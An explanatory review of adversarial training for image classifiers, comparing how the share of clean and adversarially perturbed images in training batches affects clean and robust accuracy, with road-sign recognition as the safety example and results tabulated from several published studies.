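# Mixing clean and adversarial training images: accuracy and robustness in safety-critical vision

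## What is a mixed training batch, and what is it meant to protect?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 60". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on a large number of adjustable weights. During training, the network classifies a batch of labelled images, and a loss function measures its error. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and the process repeats with further batches. A mixed training batch contains both clean examples, which are unaltered images from the dataset, and adversarial examples, which an algorithm has altered within stated limits to make the classifier err. Engineers combine them in the hope that the classifier will be accurate on ordinary images and remain accurate when somebody tampers with the input.

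Road-sign recognition shows why a network may need protection from adversarial images. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three standard networks on GTSRB, a German collection of road-sign photographs in 43 classes. One of them, VGG16, classified 97.34% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 56.77% after an attack algorithm shifted each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

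A change of that size is hard to see. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a study of tampering with training data, describes changes of 4/255 on road signs as barely visible and changes of 16/255 as slightly visible. Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, found a steeper fall in accuracy on American signs, from 84.93% to 12.40% with changes limited to 0.05. Their study was small and covered one compact network. They also rescaled the images before training, so 0.05 may not mean 5% of the brightness range.

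Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a particular attack. The two can differ widely. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained only on clean examples classified none of 10,000 test inputs correctly under a 20-step attack with limits of 0.1 and 0.2. A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only when the attack and its limits are specified. For example, the VGG16 network whose accuracy fell to 56.77% under one attack kept 96.50% under a simpler attack with the same pixel limit.

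### What the attacker may change

A threat model states what an attacker can alter, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the "what" and "how much" as a set of permitted images around each original. For an original image $x$ with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the most common version is

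$$\{z \in [0,1]^d : \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. An attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Another common choice, the $L_2$ limit, caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate all the permitted change in a few pixels.

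What the attacker knows about the network matters as much as the limit. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights. A black-box attacker doesn't, and may have to craft images on a substitute network and hope they also fool the target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured accuracy under both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained to resist attack classified 50.0% of images correctly when the attacker used that network's weights, and 64.2% when the attacker ran the same attack on a separately trained copy.

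The right set of permitted changes depends on the domain, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They mention rotations, shifts and smooth distortions as alternatives to pixel limits. A sticker on a real sign, for example, changes a few pixels a great deal, so it falls outside the set defined above.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained that such small changes can have an effect because they add up across many pixels. Suppose that part of a network multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have an average size of $m$. An attacker who changes every pixel by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With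 $\epsilon = 8/255$ and weights averaging 0.1 in size, the total rises by about 9.6, although each value contributes only about 0.003 on average. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

### How an attack finds the change

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. An attack holds the weights still and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once:

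$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss. Each pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM is a one-step attack because it computes a single gradient. It would find the worst permitted image if the loss were linear, but a deep network's loss is usually nonlinear over a distance of $\epsilon$.

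Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with the bends by taking many short steps and computing a fresh gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, the set of permitted changes is $S$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. PGD-20 means 20 such steps. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2 brightness units with a limit of 8. Seven steps in one direction would cover 14 units, so the projection is needed to enforce the limit, and the extra distance gives the attack room to change direction. They also started each run from a random point inside the permitted set.

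The two road-sign accuracies for VGG16 are 96.50% under FGSM and 56.77% under 10-step PGD. PGD is generally the stronger attack, but that gap is unusually wide. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that FGSM alone produced error rates of 63% to 69% in an undefended network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On American road signs, Tadessa and colleagues measured 17.26% accuracy under FGSM with a limit of 0.10. FGSM's small effect on the German signs is therefore a poor guide to one-step attacks in general.

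PGD can also make a network look more robust than it is. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this by dividing one network's output scores by a constant, which restored the gradients without changing any classification. PGD then found far more errors. Its fixed step size is another weakness.

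Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss function unaffected by the rounding problem. The others are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend it as a minimum test for any new defence, not as proof of robustness.

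### Pure and mixed objectives

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean examples small. Mądry and colleagues replaced that goal with a worst-case one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximisation, and the network trains on the altered image instead of the original. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that this moves the weights in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and rely instead on their experiments, in which the worst-case loss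 fell steadily.

Pure adversarial training has no separate loss term for clean images. They still influence training because the unchanged image is always a permitted input, so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the clean loss. But a network with limited capacity may reduce the worst-case loss in ways that make it less accurate on clean images. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training had made the same networks usable classifiers. Their large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training with a limit of 8/255, they report 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20.

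A mixed objective writes the clean loss in explicitly. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed one in 2014:

$$\alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta, x^{adv}, y).$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the weight of the clean part, not the step size of PGD. At $\alpha = 1$ training is ordinary, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is pure adversarial training with whatever attack produced $x^{adv}$. Goodfellow and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and wrote that this first guess worked well enough that they did not explore others. Xie and Yuille (2019) took 0.5 from them as the starting point in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also uses 0.5 for its small test networks.

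The purpose of the mixture has shifted since 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues hoped it would improve accuracy on clean images as well as resistance to attack. In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the clean error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and with a larger network to 0.78% on average. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise added, of the same size as the attack. Those networks still misclassified between 86% and 91% of FGSM images, so the gain came from the direction of the changes and not from variety in the training data.

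On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell by slightly under one percentage point instead of improving. They suggested that adversarial examples make it harder for a network to memorise its training set, which helps when data are scarce but hurts when the network already struggles to fit its data. Clean examples in the batch then limit the drop in clean accuracy but do not eliminate it, since Tsipras and colleagues still observed a decline when their batches contained natural images.

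### One training step

The procedure that Kurakin and colleagues used on ImageNet makes a good worked case, because they specified the mixture in full. Each of their machines repeated these steps:

1. Draw 32 labelled images from the training set.
2. Take 16 of them and compute an adversarial version of each, using the network's weights as they stand at that moment.
3. Discard the 16 originals, and join their adversarial versions to the 16 images that remain clean.
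4. Classify all 32, compute the weighted loss, and adjust the weights once.

The next step uses new images and slightly different weights, so the attack must be run again. An image that fooled the network a thousand updates ago may no longer do so, and training on a fixed set of adversarial examples would soon do little to correct the network's current weaknesses. Adversarial training differs in this way from ordinary data augmentation, where engineers add rotated or cropped copies that do not depend on the state of the network.

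With one fixed limit $\epsilon$, the network became robust only to changes of exactly that size, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new $\epsilon$ for each image, between 0 and 16 brightness units. Their attack took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. They trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates, mainly so that many experiments could share a starting point. They insisted on putting clean and adversarial images in the same batch because their network used batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features by the mean and variance of the current batch. Later researchers have disputed whether that was wise.

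### Four ways to set the mixture

"Half adversarial" can describe several procedures. At least four settings determine how much influence the adversarial examples have, and papers do not always report all of them.

The number of adversarial examples in the batch is the most visible. Kurakin and colleagues had 16 out of 32. A separate setting is the weight of each adversarial example in the loss, and their formula keeps the two apart:

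$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L_i + \lambda \sum_{\text{adv}} L_j\right).$$

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" uses batches of $m = 32$ images, $k = 16$ of them adversarial, and counts each adversarial image $\lambda = 0.3$ times as much as a clean one. The 16 clean images contribute a weight of 16, and the 16 adversarial ones contribute $0.3 \times 16 = 4.8$. The adversarial share is therefore 50% by count but 4.8/20.8, or 23%, by weight. In the notation of Goodfellow and colleagues, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the clean loss, $\alpha$ is about 0.77. With only 4 adversarial images in the batch and the same $\lambda$, the adversarial share is 12.5% by count and 1.2/29.2, or 4%, by weight.

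| Set-up | Clean images | Adversarial images | Weight of each adversarial image | Share by count | Share by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 | 16 | 0.3 | 50% | 23% |
| Same weight, fewer adversarial images | 28 | 4 | 0.3 | 12.5% | 4% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, from 32 originals | 32 | 32 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, from 32 originals | 0 | 32 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

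Even the share by weight can understate how much adversarial images influence training. Their loss is usually higher, because the attack is designed to raise it. If their average loss were three times that of the clean images, adversarial images with 23% of the weight would contribute 47% of the total loss.

The third row of the table also differs from the first in whether a batch contains both the clean and adversarial versions of an image. Kurakin and colleagues replaced each original with its adversarial version, so each image appeared in only one form in a batch. The objective of Goodfellow and colleagues uses both versions, which doubles the number of images. Xie and Yuille label this arrangement "100% adv + 100% clean" because it includes all the adversarial images and all the clean ones, so the adversarial share is 50%. They then kept every adversarial image and removed 20%, 40%, 60%,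 80% and 100% of the clean ones. Removing 60% leaves 40 clean images for every 100 adversarial ones, an adversarial share of 71% by count.

Finally, the number of attacked images in a batch can be random. *Puzzle Mix* (2020), a method that blends pairs of training images into one, adds an adversarial change to each image with probability $p$. Its main experiments use $p = 0.1$, and a further set varies $p$ from 0 to 0.30. With $p = 0.1$, a batch of 32 contains 3.2 attacked images on average, but the number varies, and about 3% of batches contain none. A fixed count of three would give nearly the same average without the variation. The difference may matter little over a long training run, though it matters more for a network whose layers compute statistics from each batch.

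### What the adversarial images cost

Making adversarial examples takes computing time, and for strong attacks it takes most of the time. An ordinary update sends each image forward through the network once, to get the loss, and backward once, to get the gradient. Every step of a gradient attack needs another forward and backward pass. If an $N$-step attack alters $k$ images in a batch of $m$ and replaces the originals, the update costs roughly

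$$1 + \frac{Nk}{m}$$

times as much as an ordinary one. For the half-adversarial batches of Kurakin and colleagues, with a one-step attack, that comes to 1.5. For the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, with 7 steps on every image, it comes to 8. Xie and Yuille used 30 steps on every image and kept the originals as well, which makes 32. These are counts of passes and not measured times, but they show how quickly the bill grows.

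Computing demands, as well as accuracy, shaped the early mixtures. Kurakin and colleagues tried multi-step attacks during training and gave them up, reporting that they required heavy computation and did not improve robustness. Apart from any effect on clean accuracy, keeping the adversarial share low also saves computation. With a 7-step attack, altering 4 images out of 32 takes less than twice the computation of an ordinary update.

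### Why clean accuracy is a safety matter

For a classifier that steers a machine, both clean accuracy and robust accuracy matter for safety, because an error on an unaltered image can do the same harm as an error under attack. A car that mistakes a "Speed Limit 20" sign for a "Speed Limit 70" sign may speed up whether or not an attacker caused the error.

Gao and colleagues measured this with failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank faults by likelihood and harm. They gave every possible confusion between two signs a severity level. Level 0 is harmless, such as taking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing, level 1 has minor effects, and level 2 could lead to a serious accident. Their three networks made 33, 20 and 16 level 2 errors on about 6,300 clean test images.

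VGG16 made the 20 severe errors, out of about 168 errors on clean images, so roughly one in eight was of the most dangerous kind. If a training method lowered its clean accuracy by one more point, and the new errors followed the same pattern, it would make about 63 more errors on the same test, seven or eight of them severe. Under 10-step PGD with a limit of 0.03, severe errors rose to 195. Protection against such attacks is worth having, but its value depends on how often they occur. If one in every thousand images were attacked, then among a million images VGG16 would make about 3,160 severe errors on clean input and about 31 on attacked input.

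That sum gives every image equal weight, which does not reflect real driving. A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, the test images are not a random sample of driving, and an attacker can choose the sign and the moment that do the most damage. Accuracy alone also does not determine the number of severe errors. On ArTS, a second collection of road signs, the network EfficientNetB0 had higher accuracy under PGD than VGG16 (92.14% compared with 90.24%) but made more severe errors (40 compared with 26).

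## What happens to accuracy as the share of adversarial examples rises?

As the adversarial share rises, clean accuracy usually falls, slowly at first and then faster as the last clean images are removed. Robust accuracy usually rises, but how much, and whether it keeps rising past a share of one half, depends on the attack used to measure it. Researchers study this with sweeps, training several networks that differ mainly in the adversarial share and testing them on the same images. Two early sweeps on ImageNet led to opposite advice. Kurakin and colleagues settled on half-adversarial batches in 2016, while Xie and Yuille got their most robust network in 2019 by removing every clean image.

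### One-step attacks on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a standard image network, on batches of 32 images and varied the number of adversarial images in each batch from 0 to 32. They tested each network on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, both unaltered and altered by the same one-step, least-likely-class attack used in training.

| Adversarial images out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Attack, limit 2/255 | Attack, limit 8/255 | Attack, limit 16/255 |
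|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Using four adversarial images out of 32 raised accuracy under attack from 27.8% to 69.4% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, about 86% of the largest improvement in the sweep. Any change in clean accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, which can shift each figure by about 0.4 points either way with 50,000 test images. Going from 16 adversarial images to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and changed accuracy under attack by less than half a point, up or down. Kurakin and colleagues therefore used 16 in most of their other experiments.

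"Half" may not describe the mixture well, because Kurakin and colleagues don't state whether the weight of 0.3 they usually gave each adversarial image applied in the sweep. If it did, the adversarial shares by weight were 4%, 9%, 23%, 47% and 100%, and robust accuracy levelled off at about a quarter adversarial, not half. The results for all-clean and all-adversarial batches don't depend on the weight, because every image in such a batch has the same influence.

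The share can also vary over the course of training. Kurakin and colleagues extended their opening period of clean-only training from 10,000 updates to 20,000 or 40,000. Clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points, but the longer delays reduced accuracy on images with large adversarial changes by up to 4%.

A bigger problem with the sweep is its weak test attack. The network trained with 16 adversarial images per batch scored higher at a limit of 8/255 (76.1%) than at 2/255 (73.8%). Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so accuracy under the worst permitted change cannot rise with the limit. The one-step attack must have missed changes within the wider limit that would have caused more errors.

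Training on one-step adversarial examples gave little protection against attacks that take many small steps. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step towards the least likely class, one brightness unit at a time, taking 10 steps for a limit of 8/255 and 20 for 16/255. A network trained on one-step examples classified 3.0% of images correctly at the smaller limit and 1.5% at the larger, compared with 1.8% and 0.7% for an undefended network. Under a repeated version of FGSM at 8/255, it did slightly worse than the undefended network, with 23.5% against 26.4%. They didn't run these attacks on the other mixtures, so their comparison of mixtures doesn't show how the share of adversarial examples affects robustness against anything stronger than a single step.

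One argument for one-step training is that images from multi-step methods transfer poorly from the substitute network to the target in a black-box attack. Of the FGSM images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 at a perturbation limit of 16/255, 56% also fooled a second copy, compared with 13% for the repeated least-likely-class attack. This argument doesn't apply when the attacker has the target's weights.

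### Label leaking

FGSM can also fail as a test by making images easier to classify. When Kurakin and colleagues used it for both training and testing, their network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

They call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel, so the pattern of changes carries information about that label. For a linear classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every stop sign and its exact negative to every speed-limit sign. A more flexible network that trains on such images can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it, without becoming any better at recognising signs under attack.

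By their definition, a label has leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the correct label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. The effect disappeared when they switched to the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the correct label. A network they trained and tested with this attack scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack at 8/255. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to recognise.

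Label leaking had gone unnoticed in earlier work because it was small there. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the handwritten-digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused. On ImageNet, the leak was large enough to push accuracy under attack above clean accuracy. It could be particularly misleading in a sweep of the adversarial share, since a higher share of FGSM images gives the network more examples from which to learn the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues advise against using FGSM for testing and suggest replacing the correct label in its formula with the class the network predicts.

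### Removing the clean images

Three years later, Xie and Yuille ran their sweep with a much stronger attack, 30-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet, starting with batches that were half adversarial and removing the clean images in steps of 20% until only adversarial images remained. They tested the models against PGD with 10 to 2,000 steps.

| Clean images kept | Adversarial share by count | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
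|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 56% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 63% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 71% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 83% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 100% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

With 10 attack steps, the half-adversarial network looks better than the purely adversarial one on both measures. When the same networks are attacked with 2,000 steps, the half-adversarial network's robust accuracy is little more than half as high as the other's. Between 100 and 2,000 steps, the purely adversarial network lost 2.5 points and the half-adversarial one lost 14.7. Many images fool the half-adversarial network, but PGD needs many steps to find them, so a short test ranks the two networks in the wrong order. Even 2,000 steps may overstate the half-adversarial network's robustness,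 because its accuracy was still falling between 500 steps (26.6%) and 2,000.

Robust accuracy under PGD-2000 doesn't rise steadily with the share of adversarial examples. It drops to 15.3% when 60% of the clean images remain, then nearly doubles at the next step. Xie and Yuille don't explain the dip, and they report only one figure for each mixture, so it could be chance variation in a single training run. Under PGD-100, the same network shows no dip.

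Clean accuracy falls as the share of adversarial examples rises, but the robustness gained for each point lost varies. Between shares of 50% and 71%, the networks lost 4.1 points of clean accuracy and gained 8.2 points under PGD-2000. Between 71% and 83%, they lost 5.9 and gained only 3.0. From 83% to pure adversarial training, they lost 5.7 and gained 7.1. Because the trade-off is so uneven in the middle of the sweep, the results are firm evidence about the two ends but only rough evidence about the shares between them.

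Batch size and the weighting of clean and adversarial images also complicate the comparison. Removing the clean images shrinks each update from 200 images for every 100 adversarial ones to 100. This probably matters little, because accuracy under PGD-2000 stayed between 41.9% and 43.3% when Xie and Yuille varied the batch size from 512 to 8,192 in a version of pure adversarial training. They state no weights for the intermediate mixes, so the adversarial share by weight may not have followed the share by count.

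All these attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. Every network in the table would probably have lower robust accuracy against an attacker who accepts any wrong class, because that attacker has an easier task.

Xie and Yuille also weakened the training attack, which hurt the mixed network far more than the purely adversarial one.

| Steps in the training attack | Half adversarial, PGD-10 | Half adversarial, PGD-2000 | All adversarial, PGD-10 | All adversarial, PGD-2000 |
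|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56.2% | 20.9% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| 20 | 55.9% | 13.6% | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 56.6% | 3.2% | 53.6% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 0.0% | 54.0% | 35.9% |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who trains on mixed batches. A team that trained and tested with 10 steps would measure 56.6% and prefer the mixture, although an attacker using more steps could fool the network on nearly every image. Pure adversarial training lost only 3.3 points when the training attack was cut from 30 steps to 5.

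Xie and Yuille blame the network's batch normalisation layers, which compute shared statistics from two unlike kinds of image. But they found that with a limit of 8/255, ImageNet networks trained on mixed batches did hold up under strong attack. They cite earlier work with the same outcome on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. They suggest that clean and adversarial images are more alike when the limit is small or the dataset is simple, so one network can handle both.

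### Half and half on smaller images

Tsipras and colleagues tested that milder setting in 2018. They had seen clean accuracy fall under adversarial training and wanted to know whether the lack of clean images was the cause, so they compared batches that were half clean and half adversarial with purely adversarial ones. The attack was PGD from a random starting point, with the same perturbation limit in training and testing. MNIST limits are on a scale from 0 to 1.

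| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy, half | Clean accuracy, all adversarial | Robust accuracy, half | Robust accuracy, all adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.43% | 99.36% | 95.29% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.22% | 98.99% | 90.79% | 92.86% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.17% | 97.37% | 89.51% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 90.13% | 89.64% | 69.10% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 88.27% | 86.54% | 55.60% | 57.79% |
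| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.72% | 79.57% | 37.56% | 41.93% |

Ordinary training gave 99.31% clean accuracy on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, including clean images as half of each batch recovered only part of the clean accuracy lost to pure adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it recovered 5.2 of the 12.6 points lost, while robust accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Tsipras and colleagues describe the tradeoff as roughly proportional.

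The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy differs between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the mixture lost between 0.8 and 1.7 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it recovered, depending on the limit. In the 2019 ImageNet sweep, the half-and-half network had 15.7 points more clean accuracy than the purely adversarial one and 18.3 points less accuracy under PGD-2000, a loss of about 1.2 points for each point gained. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, the mixture recovered 1.8 points of clean accuracy and lost only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. At a limit of 0.1, it did better on both measures, but only by 7 and 24 images out of 10,000, which could be chance.

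Comparing one mixture with the two extremes can't show which share is best. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) indirectly tested more mixtures on CIFAR-10 by giving the attack wrong labels for a random 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training images. PGD changes an image to raise the loss for whatever label it receives. If it receives "cat" for a picture of a ship, it moves the picture away from "cat", which usually leaves it well inside the region that the network classifies as "ship". The altered picture is then about as easy to classify as the original. The network still learned from the correct labels, so the wrong labels in effect replaced part of each batch with nearly clean images.

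Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small network, against 10-step PGD at 8/255. They tested it with AutoAttack at the same limit, the most demanding test in any of the sweeps that cover adversarial shares from half upwards. As the proportion of wrong labels rose, clean accuracy consistently rose and robust accuracy consistently fell. They found no intermediate mixture more robust than pure adversarial training. The replaced images were not truly clean, since PGD had still altered their pixels, but the network's average loss on them was almost identical to its loss on untouched images.

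### Small adversarial shares

Engineers who mainly want clean accuracy might prefer an adversarial share well below half. The image-blending method *Puzzle Mix*, for example, gives each original image a 10% chance of an adversarial change. It uses a one-step attack from a random starting point, then scales the result down by a random factor between 0 and 1.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adversarial changes barely reduced clean accuracy, from 84.05% to 83.99%, and raised accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 from 36.3% to 52.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell further, from 63.5% to 61.5%, while accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 rose from 7.5% to 17.9%.

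Under PGD with 7 steps, however, the CIFAR-100 network classified only 9.8% of images correctly. The result resembles the one-step ImageNet sweep, where a small number of adversarial images also appeared to add a lot of protection with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Leaving out the random scaling in *Puzzle Mix* raised accuracy under FGSM by 4.0 points but lowered it under PGD by 1.0.

The way adversarial images are spread through the training data can matter as much as their number. In one variant from the same paper, the two images of a pair shared a single random draw, so either both received an adversarial change or neither did. The share of attacked originals remained 10%, but the share of blended images with any adversarial content fell from 19% to 10%. Accuracy under FGSM dropped from 52.8% to 34.1%, slightly below the level without any adversarial changes.

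### One network for many limits

The experiments so far train each network for one purpose, with a fixed or random limit and no information about the attack at test time. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a single network for several limits and told it which one to expect. Their method takes the limit $\epsilon$ as a second input, alongside the image. A small added network turns $\epsilon$ into a scale $\Gamma(\epsilon)$ and a shift $B(\epsilon)$, which adjust the features $F(x)$ inside the main network:

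$$(1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)) \odot F(x) + B(\epsilon).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature has its own scale. During training, the method draws a limit at random for each image from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness units. A limit of 0 gives a clean image, and its probability is

$$p = \frac{M}{M + 4},$$

where $M$ is a number that the engineer chooses and 4 is the number of nonzero limits, which share the remaining probability equally. Hou and Liu varied $M$ from 1 to 4 on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. They trained for 200 passes through the data and tested with PGD-20.

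| M | Adversarial share | Share at limit 8/255 | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attack at 8/255 | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| 3 | 57% | 14% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 4 | 50% | 12.5% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 94.91% | 43.71% |

The best mixture differed between the two networks. ResNet-18 was most robust at an adversarial share of 57%, where it also had its highest clean accuracy. WideResNet was most robust at 80%, and its robust accuracy fell by 4.6 points when the share was reduced to 50%. On CIFAR-100, a larger share of clean images clearly improved clean accuracy (from 64.5% to 68.7% for ResNet-18) but hardly changed accuracy on adversarial images at 8/255. Hou and Liu conclude that a moderate bias towards clean images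 gives the best balance, but their WideResNet results on CIFAR-10 support this only weakly.

The clean and robust figures in each row use the same weights but different settings. The network received a limit of 0 for clean images and 8/255 for attacked ones. In practice, the setting would have to be chosen without knowing whether somebody has tampered with a sign. With the input fixed at 8/255, the ResNet-18 version at $M = 3$ scored 87.44% on clean images and 45.16% under attack. With the input fixed at 0, it kept its 93.85% clean accuracy but scored only 11.68% under attack. Choosing the setting in advance therefore brings back much of the trade-off that the table appears to avoid.

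At the fixed setting of 8/255, the network still beat ordinary adversarial training, which reached 84.07% on clean images and 43.10% under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, however, the new method reached 25.28% and ordinary adversarial training 31.29%. For WideResNet the gap was wider, 24.47% against 37.51%. These figures contradict the paper's claim that the method matches or beats the best alternative at every limit under all the attacks tried. Hou and Liu compared the four mixtures only under PGD-20, so a different one might be best under AutoAttack.

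### Why the studies disagree about the best share

Across the sweeps, the adversarial share with the highest robust accuracy ranges from just over half to 100%.

| Sweep | Test attack | Adversarial shares tested | Most robust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | One step, 8/255 | 0% to 100% | 75% |
| Xie and Yuille | PGD-10, 16/255 | 50% to 100% | 56% |
| Xie and Yuille | PGD-2000, 16/255 | 50% to 100% | 100% |
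| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | 0%, 50%, 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AutoAttack, 8/255 | About 50% to 100% | 100% |
| Hou and Liu, ResNet-18 | PGD-20, 8/255 | 50% to 80% | 57% |
| Hou and Liu, WideResNet | PGD-20, 8/255 | 50% to 80% | 80% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the test attack. The two rows for Xie and Yuille describe the same networks, but changing the number of attack steps moves the best share of adversarial examples from 56% to 100%. Similarly, the one-step sweep of 2016 probably levelled off because half a batch of one-step examples was enough to make the network resist one-step attacks, so adding more helped little.

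The effect of the adversarial share on robust accuracy depends on the perturbation limit and the dataset. Replacing half the adversarial images with clean ones lowered robust accuracy by less than a point on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 2/255, by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by 18.3 points on ImageNet at 16/255. Someone who tested only small perturbations on CIFAR-10 could reasonably conclude that the share hardly matters.

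"Share" also refers to different quantities. In the sweep by Hou and Liu, an adversarial share of 57% means that only 14% of all images were attacked at the limit used in the test, while the other adversarial images had smaller changes. That is hard to compare with a batch in which every adversarial image is changed by the full 16/255. The unknown weights in both ImageNet sweeps make comparison harder.

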